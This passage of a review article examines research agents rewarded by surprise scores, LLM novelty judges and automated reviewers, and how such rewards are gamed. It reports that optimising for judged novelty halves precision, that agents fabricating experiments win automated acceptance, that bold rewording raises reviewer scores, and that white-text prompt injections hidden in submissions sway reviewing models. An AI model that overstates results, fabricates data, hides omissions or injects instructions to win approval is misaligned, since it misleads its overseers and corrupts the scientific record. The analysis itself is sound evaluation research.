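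If the check is accurate, faulty experiments are a small part of the problem. In later runs of AutoDiscovery, about 85 of every 200 hypotheses counted as surprises. Even if 2% of experiments were faulty and all of those produced surprises, they would account for only about 5% of the surprises. But a sensible experiment, carried out correctly, can still give the wrong answer because of bad luck, low statistical power or confounding, where a third factor drives both of the things being compared. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that, without human oversight, agents that invent attributes missing from the dataset may produce scientifically spurious findings.

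### Tests by other groups

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested AutoDiscovery on 15 artificial datasets where the right answers were known. Together they contain 351 planted causes, along with decoys that correlate with an outcome but don't affect it. To check a claim, the evaluator changes a variable in the program that generates the data and observes the effect. A claim counts as correct only if it gets the form, direction and conditions of the effect right, and its size to within 10%.

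AutoDiscovery's precision was 0.21, so about four in five of its claims failed this strict test. The coding agent Claude Code reached 0.31, and the paper's new agent reached 0.47. A language model that was given only summaries and 1,000 rows, and couldn't run code, reached 0.18. All four used the same underlying model, so AutoDiscovery's experiments brought it only slightly above informed guessing. Many of the failures probably come from mistaking correlation for cause, or from describing a real effect wrongly. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the failures, because each dataset has at least a million rows.

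The paper suggests that rewarding surprise may steer AutoDiscovery toward unexpected correlations and away from real causes that seem ordinary. That would fit the results, but the paper didn't test AutoDiscovery with another reward. ReAct, an agent that doesn't search for surprise, did much worse, with a precision of 0.09.

The evidence from real data is also mixed. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, compared several agents on 40 tasks and had a language model rate how well the evidence supported each claim, from 1 to 5. AutoDiscovery averaged 3.70 and a plain coding agent 4.22. The language model rated 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims as both well supported and valuable, compared with 12.3% for the plain agent. But on the 13 tasks from BLADE, a collection of datasets that AutoDiscovery's developers had also used, AutoDiscovery's evidence scored higher than the plain agent's.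 Each agent could run code only 40 times per task, which gives a tree search few results to use in choosing what to explore next.

One of the BLADE datasets records how feminine hurricanes' names are and how many people each storm killed. AutoDiscovery's model first put the probability that low air pressure and a feminine name together increase deaths at 0.27, then raised it to 0.58 after the analysis. The agent that Chen and colleagues built attributed the apparent link between names and deaths to the 1960s, when hurricanes had only female names and several storms were catastrophic. If that explanation is right, AutoDiscovery's surprise would be misleading even if its code calculated everything correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward measures a change in a model's beliefs, which need not surprise scientists.

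### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

AutoDiscovery's original score can also reward essentially the same finding twice, even when that finding is true. The score is computed from the model's prior belief, but the model isn't told what the search has already found when it gives that belief. After finding that small schools do worse on a test, the agent can be rewarded again for finding that large schools do better.

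In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), the developers measured how often this happens. They ran the search three times on each of five datasets, testing 200 hypotheses per run. They asked GPT-5-mini twice for its belief in each hypothesis before showing it the result, once with no context and once with the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their outcomes. In this version, a surprise is a change of at least 0.3 in average belief.

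When the earlier findings were taken into account, 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared. New ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, because the earlier findings were sometimes misleading. Overall, the number of surprises fell by about 37%.

Human experts, who saw only the five most similar earlier findings for each hypothesis, found less redundancy. They judged that earlier findings already largely implied 13 of 44 surprises (29.5%) in neuroscience and 8 of 32 (25%) in social science. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

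Rewarding only surprises that remain after the model has seen the earlier findings made almost no difference to how many such surprises the search found. The reward affects which branch the search picks, but AutoDiscovery then chooses at random among hypotheses it has already written for that branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it chooses. Their new version discards a hypothesis if the earlier findings already move the model's belief by more than 0.2, and it prefers hypotheses unlike those it has tested. It also removes near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

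Together, these changes raised the number of remaining surprises by about 31%, or 41 per run of 500 hypotheses. The improvement was only 13% over a version of the old search that also removed duplicates, so about half of the gain came from removing them. GPT-5-mini's beliefs both guided the new search and determined its score, so the gain shows that the agent repeats itself less, not that more of its findings are true.

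### Error, redundancy and discovery

The school example can produce all three kinds of surprise. When the agent first finds that small schools do worse, the finding is a discovery if it is true and nobody had reason to expect it. After that, the finding that large schools do better is redundant. If small schools only seemed to do worse because the agent's code counted missing scores as zeros, the surprise is an error. The original formula rewards all three, but two checks can usually distinguish them.

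| Source of the surprise | With earlier findings in view | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | still surprising | holds up |
| Redundancy | no longer surprising | holds up if the earlier findings were right |
| Error | usually still surprising | usually fails |

The new version of AutoDiscovery applies only the first check, which can't separate errors from discoveries. It could even increase the share of errors, because true findings about a dataset tend to support one another, while an isolated mistake is hard to predict from other findings. If a run produces 85 surprises, of which 10 are errors and 32 are true but redundant, removing the redundant ones raises the share of errors from 12% to 19%. Some redundant results are also useful for rechecking an earlier claim, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting.

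Wrong results can also support one another. If the agent misreads a column, every analysis that uses it may be wrong in the same direction, and each result will be less surprising to the model than the last. The filter would then remove most of these results but keep the first. New data might not expose the error if the same code processes them, so someone also has to check the code.

So far, only scattered cases have gone through the second check. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery*, published with the tool's release in February 2026, describes work by Sanchaita Hazra, an economist at the University of Utah. She studied how academics edit abstracts written by AI. AutoDiscovery found that academics with doctorates made substantially more changes than those with lower degrees, an effect she hadn't been looking for. She later confirmed it independently, though Ai2 doesn't say whether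 she used new data. In cancer research, the tool recovered several results that doctors already expected, such as the importance of immune activity in melanoma. It also suggested new hypotheses about melanoma and the spread of breast cancer, which the researchers were still testing.

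## What happens when ideas are optimised for a judge's sense of novelty?

AutoDiscovery's developers avoided ratings of interestingness, but many other systems keep, drop or rewrite ideas according to how novel a language model rates them. Yang and Shi, who could check every claim this process produced, found that optimising for the novelty rating cut the share of true claims by roughly half to two-thirds.

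### Claims with known answers

Yang and Shi used two published tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three datasets. The networks differ only in what six connections do, with five options for each connection, including removal. HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of another simple network on several prediction tasks, and Yang and Shi used three of those tasks.

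Each claim is that a change to the network helps more, or less, under some condition. For example, an agent might claim that putting a 3×3 convolution (a filter that combines neighbouring pixels) on connection 2 helps less when connection 0 is missing. This is easy to guess, because connection 2 gets its only input through connection 0. To check it, Yang and Shi average the effect of the change over the 2,500 networks without connection 0 and the 10,000 with it. The claim counts as true only if the two averages differ by at least 2 percentage points in the stated direction on all three datasets. The differences are 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 points, so the claim narrowly counts as false.

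NAS-Bench-201 allows 1,740 such claims, of which 198 are true. HPOBench allows 296, of which 41 are true. An agent that picked claims at random would be right about one time in eight.

To measure surprise, Yang and Shi had a panel of language models rate every possible claim without seeing any results. Each model gave three probabilities: that the change helps more under the condition, that it helps less, and that there is no consistent difference. The main panel consisted of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, minus the model that had generated the claims. Yang and Shi then calibrated the panel's average against the tables. If π is the calibrated probability, and *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the score for a run of about ten claims is:

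*R* = sum of (*T* − π) over the run's claims

*R* is the number of true claims minus the number the panel expected to be true. A claim that the panel gave a 20% chance of being true adds 0.8 if it is true and subtracts 0.2 if it is false. At 90%, those figures are 0.1 and 0.9. *R* measures how surprising claims are to other language models, which may differ from how surprising they are to experts. Because *R* can rise while precision collapses, Yang and Shi count a gain as an improvement only if precision is at least 80% of the comparison's.

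### Rewriting the instructions to please a judge

The baseline agent asks a model for ten hypotheses that it believes are true. An optimiser, also a language model, then tried to improve on this by rewriting the harness, the instructions and steps around the model. It proposed three harnesses in each of three rounds, and Yang and Shi ran each one six times. As the judge, Claude Opus gave the results separate ratings for novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10.

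The optimiser developed its harness with Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201. Yang and Shi then used the harness unchanged with two other models and on HPOBench, doing 24 new runs for each combination. They had predicted in a preregistration that ratings would rise and precision would fall.

| Benchmark | Model | Precision, baseline | Precision, optimised | Judge's score (of 20), baseline | Judge's score, optimised |
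|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .79 | .43 | – | – |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus 5.5 | .87 | .28 | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | .69 | .26 | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .82 | .43 | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | .90 | .42 | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | .89 | .35 | 8.33 | 8.63 |

Precision fell by 46–68%, while the judge's score rose by less than two points out of 20. The judge didn't rate Sonnet's NAS-Bench-201 runs at first, but a later round of judging showed a rise of 0.67 there too.

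The new harness reads like ordinary advice on how to be original, and it contains no instruction to make false claims. The main change is a ban on two types of claim "because experts find them obvious". In the first type, the condition is about the part that the agent is changing, so the claim often amounts to saying that an upgrade helps more when it replaces something weak. In the second, the condition leaves the changed part with nothing to do, as in the example about connection 0.

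The banned types of claim are also the types most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible claims of the first type are true, compared with 17.3% of claims about removing some other connection (a group that includes the second banned type) and 6.7% of the remaining claims. Sonnet originally made 68% of its claims from the first type and 3% from the remaining ones. Under the new harness, it made 3% from the first type and 74% from the remaining ones. An agent that avoids obvious claims therefore gives up many of the claims most likely to be true.

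### Different claims or worse claims?

The ban alone would lower precision even if the agent were just as accurate on each type of claim, so Yang and Shi compared precision within types. On HPOBench, every claim from the optimised harness was of the remaining type, and 35–43% of them were true. The baseline agents also made many claims of that type, and 80–96% of theirs were true. So on HPOBench, the harness lowered precision even within the same type of claim.

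On NAS-Bench-201, the baseline agents made only 14 claims of the remaining type in 72 runs, too few for a comparison. Both versions made claims about removing another connection, and the optimised harness lowered precision on these from .65 to .49 for Sonnet and from .89 to .52 for Opus, but hardly at all for GPT.

Another rule in the harness may explain the loss within types. The agent had to favour claims where an informed expert "could plausibly bet on either direction", and explain why the opposite might also hold. If both directions are equally likely and it is also possible that there is no consistent effect, fewer than half of such claims will be true. The precision on HPOBench fits this.

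The judge's ratings contained some information about truth. In 72 runs before any optimisation, the quality rating tended to be higher when more of the claims were true (a correlation of .53), and the novelty rating tended to be higher when the panel found the claims less likely (a correlation of −.58 with the panel's average prior). When GPT judged the same sets of claims, it rated the optimised ones higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six combinations, and its total rose by at most a third of a point. A developer who had looked at the two ratings separately, or used a second judge, might have noticed the problem.

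Persuasive writing explains only part of the effect. The judge had seen each claim with a one-sentence reason, which the agent wrote following instructions in the harness. When Yang and Shi removed these reasons, the judge still preferred the optimised claims in four of the six combinations, always because of novelty.

All of these results come from one harness, produced by a single run of the optimiser. Yang and Shi conclude that optimising for a judge can reduce precision, but they make no claim about how often it does. They also tried the harness on a private table from another field, where precision fell from .40 to .03, about the level of random guessing. That test had only eight runs per version, and they don't rely on it.

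### Keeping what other models doubt

The optimiser also produced a harness that found more surprising claims without losing precision when its score counted only true claims that other models had rated below 50%. That score later turned out to favour claims in one direction, so Yang and Shi evaluated the harness with *R* instead.

The resulting two-step agent drafts 30 claims, then is instructed to keep 10 to which it assigns a probability of at least 55% but predicts other models will assign less than 50%. In Yang and Shi's test with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, its *R* was 1.77 higher per run than the baseline agent's, and its precision was .83 compared with .79.

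The second step seems to matter more than the larger pool of drafts. Picking 10 claims at random from the same pools gave an *R* of 1.32 and a precision of about .75, while the agent's choices gave an *R* of 2.87 and a precision of .83. When Yang and Shi instead told the agent to keep the 10 claims most likely to be true, precision was .82 but *R* was only 0.91. In this test, looking for claims that others doubt did not lower precision.

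The same kind of optimiser produced both harnesses, but only the second harness's score depended on whether claims were true. A third score, the number of true claims, led to safer claims that the panel already expected. This pattern suggests that seeking surprise does less harm when the optimiser can also check which claims are true. Most research has no such table of answers, although the two-step agent doesn't need one once the optimiser has written the agent's instructions.

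Yang and Shi have several doubts about how robust the gain is. They chose this harness in hindsight from 19 evaluations, although they then confirmed it in new runs. It came from one of two optimiser runs, and the other ended with the baseline agent. The confirmed gain also depends heavily on a few recurring claims. Only 93 of the agent's 240 claims are distinct, and without the 10 that contributed most, the advantage over the original baseline falls to 0.07. That test is harsh because it deliberately removes the claims that helped most.

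A fairer test treats the claims, as well as the runs, as a random sample. The 90% interval for the gain then widens from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. If Sonnet's own blind ratings replace the panel's, the gain is no longer clearly above zero.

Of the 1.77 gain, 1.04 comes from true claims and the rest from avoiding false ones, which has little to do with discovery. The largest single contribution comes from avoiding the claim about connection 0. The baseline agent proposes it often, and the calibrated panel gives it a 97% chance, but it misses the threshold by 0.07 points on one dataset.

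It isn't clear that the model follows the written rule. In separate blind ratings, Sonnet gave 55% or higher to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. The panel did doubt more of the kept claims than the dropped ones (67% against 54%), but only 5 of the 24 selection replies mention other models, and in one of those Sonnet wrote, "I did not estimate how other models would rate them." The procedure may work for a reason other than the one in its instructions.

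The rule may not work elsewhere either. When Yang and Shi applied it to claims from GPT, it raised *R* on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench, compared with keeping the most likely claims. Both tables are public, so the models may also have learned some of the answers in training.

### Does later research vindicate novel ideas?

Without a table of answers, researchers can check ideas against papers that appear later, as Jiang (2026) did in *HINDSIGHT*. A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them it could draw on papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for ones whose title and abstract closely resembled an idea. An idea with no match scored zero. Any other idea got the score of its best match, weighted 60% on citations and 40% on whether a top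 conference had accepted the paper.

Another model rated the ideas for novelty. Among the 100 ideas that drew on earlier papers, the correlation between rated novelty and the later score was −0.29. Among the 100 written without any reading, it was −0.14, which could easily be chance. The model also rated the ideas written without reading as more novel on average (7.11 against 6.68), although only 42% of them matched a later paper, compared with 81% of those that drew on earlier papers.

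These matches don't show whether the ideas are true, because nobody tested them and the comparison software detects similar problems and methods without checking whether the method worked. Citations and conference acceptance also partly reflect popularity.

The test itself may also produce part of the negative correlation. New papers mostly resemble older ones, so an idea unlike any earlier paper is also less likely to resemble later ones. Even a perfect judge of novelty could therefore get a negative correlation on this test. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it as a trade-off.

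Another problem is that Llama's training data run to December 2023, six months into the period the model was supposed to anticipate. One of the paper's successful matches is IP-Adapter, an image-generation method that came out in August 2023, so it may already have been in that data.

The study is still useful evidence that rated novelty doesn't predict success. Some ideas the judge liked were too vague to be true or false. For instance, it gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, which matched nothing. Rewarding judged novelty could therefore fill an agent's output with untestable ideas as well as false ones.

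### How well do judges recognise novelty?

If language models measured novelty accurately, developers would at least know what they were getting in exchange for the lost precision. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested the models' accuracy with 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They converted the reviewers' scores for novelty and significance to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5. They gave seven models summaries of related papers and asked them to grade each idea in a test set and justify the grade.

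No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas graded 1. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the five grades equally. Random guessing would score about 18. GPT-5's grades were off by 0.93 points on average, while answering "3" every time would have been off by 0.86.

The models' justifications were much better than their grades and covered most of the reviewers' arguments. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same mismatch in six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the six scored above 17.1, and most of their grades were in the middle of the scale. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the reviewers' grades from the internal activity of open models at the end of their reasoning. The classifier beat the best alternative method by 22% on average,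 but its highest score was only 25.2.

Judges do better when the differences are large. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) compared highly rated ICLR papers that reviewers had praised as original with poorly rated ones they had criticised as unoriginal. Given a detailed definition of novelty, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5 out of 100. It scored 88.9 when simple AI-generated ideas replaced the unoriginal papers.

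But the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In one version, Sternlicht and colleagues showed the judge two ideas and told it that reviewers had found one novel and the other not. Deleting the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points on pairs with an AI-generated idea. It also changed the verdict on 55.8% of those pairs, so at least one of the judge's two verdicts on each of them must have been wrong. Giving judges related papers or more time to reason helped little.

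The lower accuracy could be misleading if some of the AI-generated ideas were more novel than the human ones. To check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written which idea. The professor chose the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong.

A similar bias appears when language models judge model-written research questions. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had models read the papers behind a published study and write five questions that could follow from them. Language-model judges rated these questions as highly novel and tended to prefer them to the one the study had pursued. Human experts preferred the study's question and found many of the models' questions too narrow.

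The judges' preference is partly a product of the scoring, which compares the best-rated of the five model questions with a single question from the authors. If the scores were random, a model question would win five times out of six, ignoring ties. The experts' disagreement is therefore better evidence of a problem than the judges' win rate.

An idea can also seem new because nobody recognises its source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look specifically for earlier versions of the ideas in 50 research documents written by language models. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. Automated plagiarism detectors missed them. With only 50 documents, the true share could be from about 14% to 37%. A copied idea may well be correct, so testing whether it works wouldn't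 expose the copying.

Most of the judges in these benchmarks are several generations old. Newer judges may be more accurate, but Yang and Shi used Claude Opus 5.5, and it still gave higher ratings to sets of claims that were mostly false.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Human experts can also overrate ideas that nobody has tried. In an earlier experiment, researchers in natural language processing rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of those ideas. Each was randomly assigned an idea from one of their preferred topics, without being told whether it came from a person or from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts, also unaware of the source,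 scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final averages were also lower, but with only 43 ideas, those differences could be due to chance. The winner's curse probably doesn't explain the drop, because the ideas were assigned at random rather than chosen for their high ratings.

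The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring truth, because before the experiments reviewers could only guess whether a method would work, and afterwards they could see the results. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.9 points, more than their novelty scores did.

The study also suggests that a developer who selected ideas by their appeal on paper might gain little, because the early scores were mostly only weakly related to the later ones. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was moderately negative, so picking the most exciting proposals could have been worse than picking at random. That correlation is far from certain, though, because there were only 24 AI ideas.

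## What happens when the reward is a reviewer's approval?

A novelty judge usually rates an idea from a few sentences, but a reviewer grades a whole report, including its methods, tables and conclusions. An agent can therefore also raise its grade by looking thorough and sounding confident. The reviewer knows only what the agent chose to include, so analyses the agent ran but left out won't lower its grade unless the reviewer asks about them.

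### Automated reviewers as a reward

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer is o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is given the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It reads a PDF of the paper and scores its soundness, presentation and contribution, so the soundness score measures whether the paper looks sound. Yamada and colleagues used these scores to compare versions of their system. Papers scored higher when the system ran more experiments or used a newer language model.

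The automated reviewer was tested against real decisions at ICLR. On papers from 2025, which o4-mini couldn't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human committees at NeurIPS agreed equally well when two of them judged the same papers. But the automated reviewer was much more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The comparable figure for the human committees was 17%. Those figures imply that ICLR had rejected about 44% of the papers the automated reviewer accepted.

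This validation doesn't measure correctness, because a conference decision is itself a form of approval. Yamada and colleagues did check that the code for their three workshop papers carried out the proposed ideas. Human reviewers scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions. That paper reported a negative result, which the workshop had asked for, so reviewers don't always favour positive findings.

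*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to write papers using scores from a second model, which had been trained on ICLR reviews. The first model wrote three versions of each paper, and training made it more likely to write like the best-scoring version and less likely to write like the worst. To save time, the first model made up its experimental results, so the reward couldn't depend on whether they were true.

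This training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Picking the best of 100 papers raised it to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that the same automated reviewer gave to accepted conference papers written by humans. But three human experts gave papers picked this way an average of 4.8, compared with 5.5 for a typical ICLR submission. The experts didn't grade any unselected papers, so the selection may have improved quality a little, but most of the apparent lead over human papers was an artefact of the automated reviewer.

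### Rewards from a whole field's response

Tong and colleagues rewarded predicted citations instead of a reviewer's approval. They took the reward from a judge trained on about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date. The judge picked the more cited paper 77% of the time, and 81% for papers from 2025. It also picked the better reviewed of two ICLR submissions 79% of the time, although it had never trained on review scores. Highly cited papers and well-reviewed papers therefore seem to share many features.

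After training on this judge's verdicts, the larger of the two idea-writing models beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, as judged by a panel of three other language models. With a judge that had never been trained on citations, the figure was 73%, so most of the gain didn't require information about how scientists respond to papers. The gain may also partly reflect the kind of text that language models tend to rate highly.

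Tong and colleagues didn't measure correctness either. They acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas experimentally. Si, Hashimoto and Yang had found that the scores of AI-generated ideas fell sharply once people carried them out.

### What reviewers fail to detect

Automated reviewers can approve research that never happened. In *BadScientist*, a study by Liu and colleagues, agents wrote papers without running any real experiments, and acceptance rates from automated reviewers reached 82%. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. If the reward is based only on the score, those concerns have no effect on the agent.

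*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted the preregistration details from one paper, along with a statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. None of the systems' reviews mentioned that there might be other measures. A reviewer of a cherry-picked paper also has to notice what was left out.

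An agent trained on such a reviewer's approval can respond to a visible problem by fixing it or by removing the sentence that reveals it, and Litvak's results suggest that removal will sometimes work. Evidence of the problem may remain in the agent's logs, which is one reason auditors who see the logs catch more than those who see only the paper.

Older or smaller models do much worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. The AI Scientist's review method caught 21% of the errors and the best system caught 27%. The best system had noted some of the other errors in its log but left them out of its final review.

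*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models as reviewers of 165 ICLR submissions. The models detected 12% of 145 planted errors, and 22% when told to cross-check each paper's claims. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Including the figures raised the scores the models gave and lowered their error detection. An agent could therefore gain from adding figures even if they made its mistakes harder to spot.

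Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that complained about everything would have done well, and the systems that caught more errors did tend to make more comments. *PaperCritic* (2026) addresses this by training a reviewer partly on whether another model judges each of its criticisms to be sound. Without that part of the reward, the precision of its criticisms fell sharply. But even a reviewer whose criticisms are all sound can't check data that the author left out.

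### Higher scores from the same results

An agent may be able to improve its score without changing its research. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions while preserving their scientific content. Each rewrite strengthened or weakened one aspect of the presentation. Five models, including one of the two rewriters, reviewed the rewritten papers. The table shows the average change in score from the original paper.

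| Aspect of the presentation | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

For claims and scope, caution lowered scores about twice as much as boldness raised them. An agent that limits its claims to the settings it tested would lose about 0.3 points on average, so a reward based on these scores would discourage this good habit and encourage overstatement.

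The effects varied by reviewer, and some were positive for one reviewer and negative for another. Strengthening all six aspects at once raised scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but almost not at all when GPT-5.5 did. Asking reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. Some rewrites may also have changed the substance, because the automatic checks covered items such as citations and code but not the meaning of each sentence.

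A developer gets little protection from the fact that no trick works on every reviewer. An agent in training faces only one reviewer and can try thousands of phrasings to find those that work on it. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers, though some of those increases could be chance because the model reviewers' scores were unstable.

Authors can also try to manipulate a reviewer directly. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes submissions containing instructions to the reviewing model, hidden as white text on a white background. Such instructions can raise a susceptible model's acceptance rate to nearly 100%, and ICLR now treats them as research misconduct.

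### Approval against novelty

Model reviewers tend to focus most on technical validity. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with human experts on nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers. The models often praised novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, whereas the experts made that criticism much more often. These models are therefore unlikely to mark a paper down for being unoriginal.

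AI reviewers may also pass over original work. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people rated as more novel, but GPT-4o showed no such preference. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Rewarding approval can therefore have the opposite effect on an agent from rewarding novelty. Yang and Shi's novelty judge rewarded claims that an expert might bet on either way. A reviewer focused on validity gives an agent more reason to choose a familiar question, run the standard experiments and include every table the reviewer expects. The agent's claims could then be true more often, since conventional hypotheses tend to have higher priors, but it would find fewer new things.

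Together with the results on wording, this suggests that an agent can win approval most easily by doing routine work and describing it boldly. This is still a prediction, because none of these studies trained an agent on a reviewer's approval and then checked whether its claims were true.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Liu and colleagues model what happens when reviewers can adapt as well as authors. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to get through review, and exploratory work, which is less certain to be well received. Reviewers choose between low-effort assessment, which relies on surface signals, and careful assessment, which checks the important claims. Humans and AI systems can use any of these strategies.

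Let *x* be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and *y* the share of reviews that are cheap. The two payoff equations are:

author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory work = α + β*y*

reviewer's gain from choosing cheap over careful assessment = γ + κ*x*

α is the author's gain from acceptance-oriented work when every review is careful. It combines the effort saved with any difference in the chance of acceptance. β is how much that gain grows as low-effort reviews replace careful ones. For reviewers, γ is the time a low-effort review saves at the normal workload, minus the personal benefits of being accurate and any other drawback of a low-effort review. κ is the extra saving when acceptance-oriented authors add to the workload, for example by submitting more papers.

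There are two stable outcomes if β and κ are positive and

α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ

Authors prefer exploratory work if all reviews are careful, and work aimed at acceptance if all reviews are low-effort. Reviewers prefer to review carefully if all authors explore, and to put in little effort if none do. The community can then settle into either exploration with careful review or acceptance-oriented work with low-effort review, depending on where it starts and how quickly each side adapts.

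Liu and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers, not estimates from data. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Acceptance-oriented work reduces the author's payoff by 0.1 and has a 45% chance of acceptance under careful review and 65% under low-effort review. Exploratory work reduces the payoff by 0.2 and has a 65% chance under careful review and 45% under low-effort review. If all reviews are careful, the expected payoff from acceptance-oriented work is 0.1 lower than from exploratory work (α = −0.1). Moving from all careful to all low-effort reviews shifts that difference by 0.4 in favor of acceptance-oriented work (β = 0.4), so it has the higher expected payoff once more than a quarter of reviews are low-effort. The corresponding values for reviewers are γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, so low-effort review has the higher expected payoff once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented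 work.

Both stable outcomes have the same acceptance rate, 65%, so counting publications wouldn't distinguish them. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the exploratory outcome and 0.39 in the acceptance-oriented one. But these values are assumptions. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, the acceptance-oriented outcome would be better, at 0.78 per submission.

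Partial reform can fail because each side's best choice depends on the other's. Once all reviews are cursory, an author who switches to exploratory work earns 0.25 instead of 0.55. A reviewer who switches to careful assessment while all authors are acceptance-oriented loses 0.2. If an institution pays for decisive careful reviews of half of all submissions and the rest get cursory reviews, acceptance-oriented work still earns 0.1 more than exploratory work, so authors have no reason to change. In this example, the institution would have to fund decisive careful reviews of more than 75% of submissions, or pay careful reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2, to guarantee recovery.

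Reform can also fail if it ends too soon. When both shares start at 80%, a bonus of 0.3 works if it lasts 43 of the model's time units, which don't correspond to any real period. If the bonus ends much earlier, the community returns to low-effort review.

Making papers easier to produce can destroy the good outcome even if reviewers stay careful. If acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers for every one that exploratory authors submit, they earn 0.70 under careful review, while exploratory authors earn 0.45. Research agents could create this imbalance by reducing the work each paper takes.

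A related model by You and colleagues shows why accurate reviews in the past may give little warning that authors will stop putting effort into truth. Suppose reviewers properly check a quarter of papers and judge the rest with errors that vary as much as the papers' true worth. Scores still correlate with worth at 0.8. But authors stop putting any effort into truth once polishing an unchecked paper brings more reward, on average, than even the first bit of real work. That threshold doesn't depend on how noisy the reviews are, so authors can reach it while scores still look informative. You and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should check claims instead of learning to predict human scores.

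A developer training a research agent has an advantage over a scientific community in controlling how many reports get a careful check. The quality of those checks matters as much as their number. In Liu and colleagues' example, more than 75% of reports would need a careful check before exploratory work earned more reward than acceptance-oriented work. If careful checks passed only 25% of acceptance-oriented work instead of 45%, checking more than 50% of reports would be enough.

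## Do research agents cherry-pick and overstate in practice?

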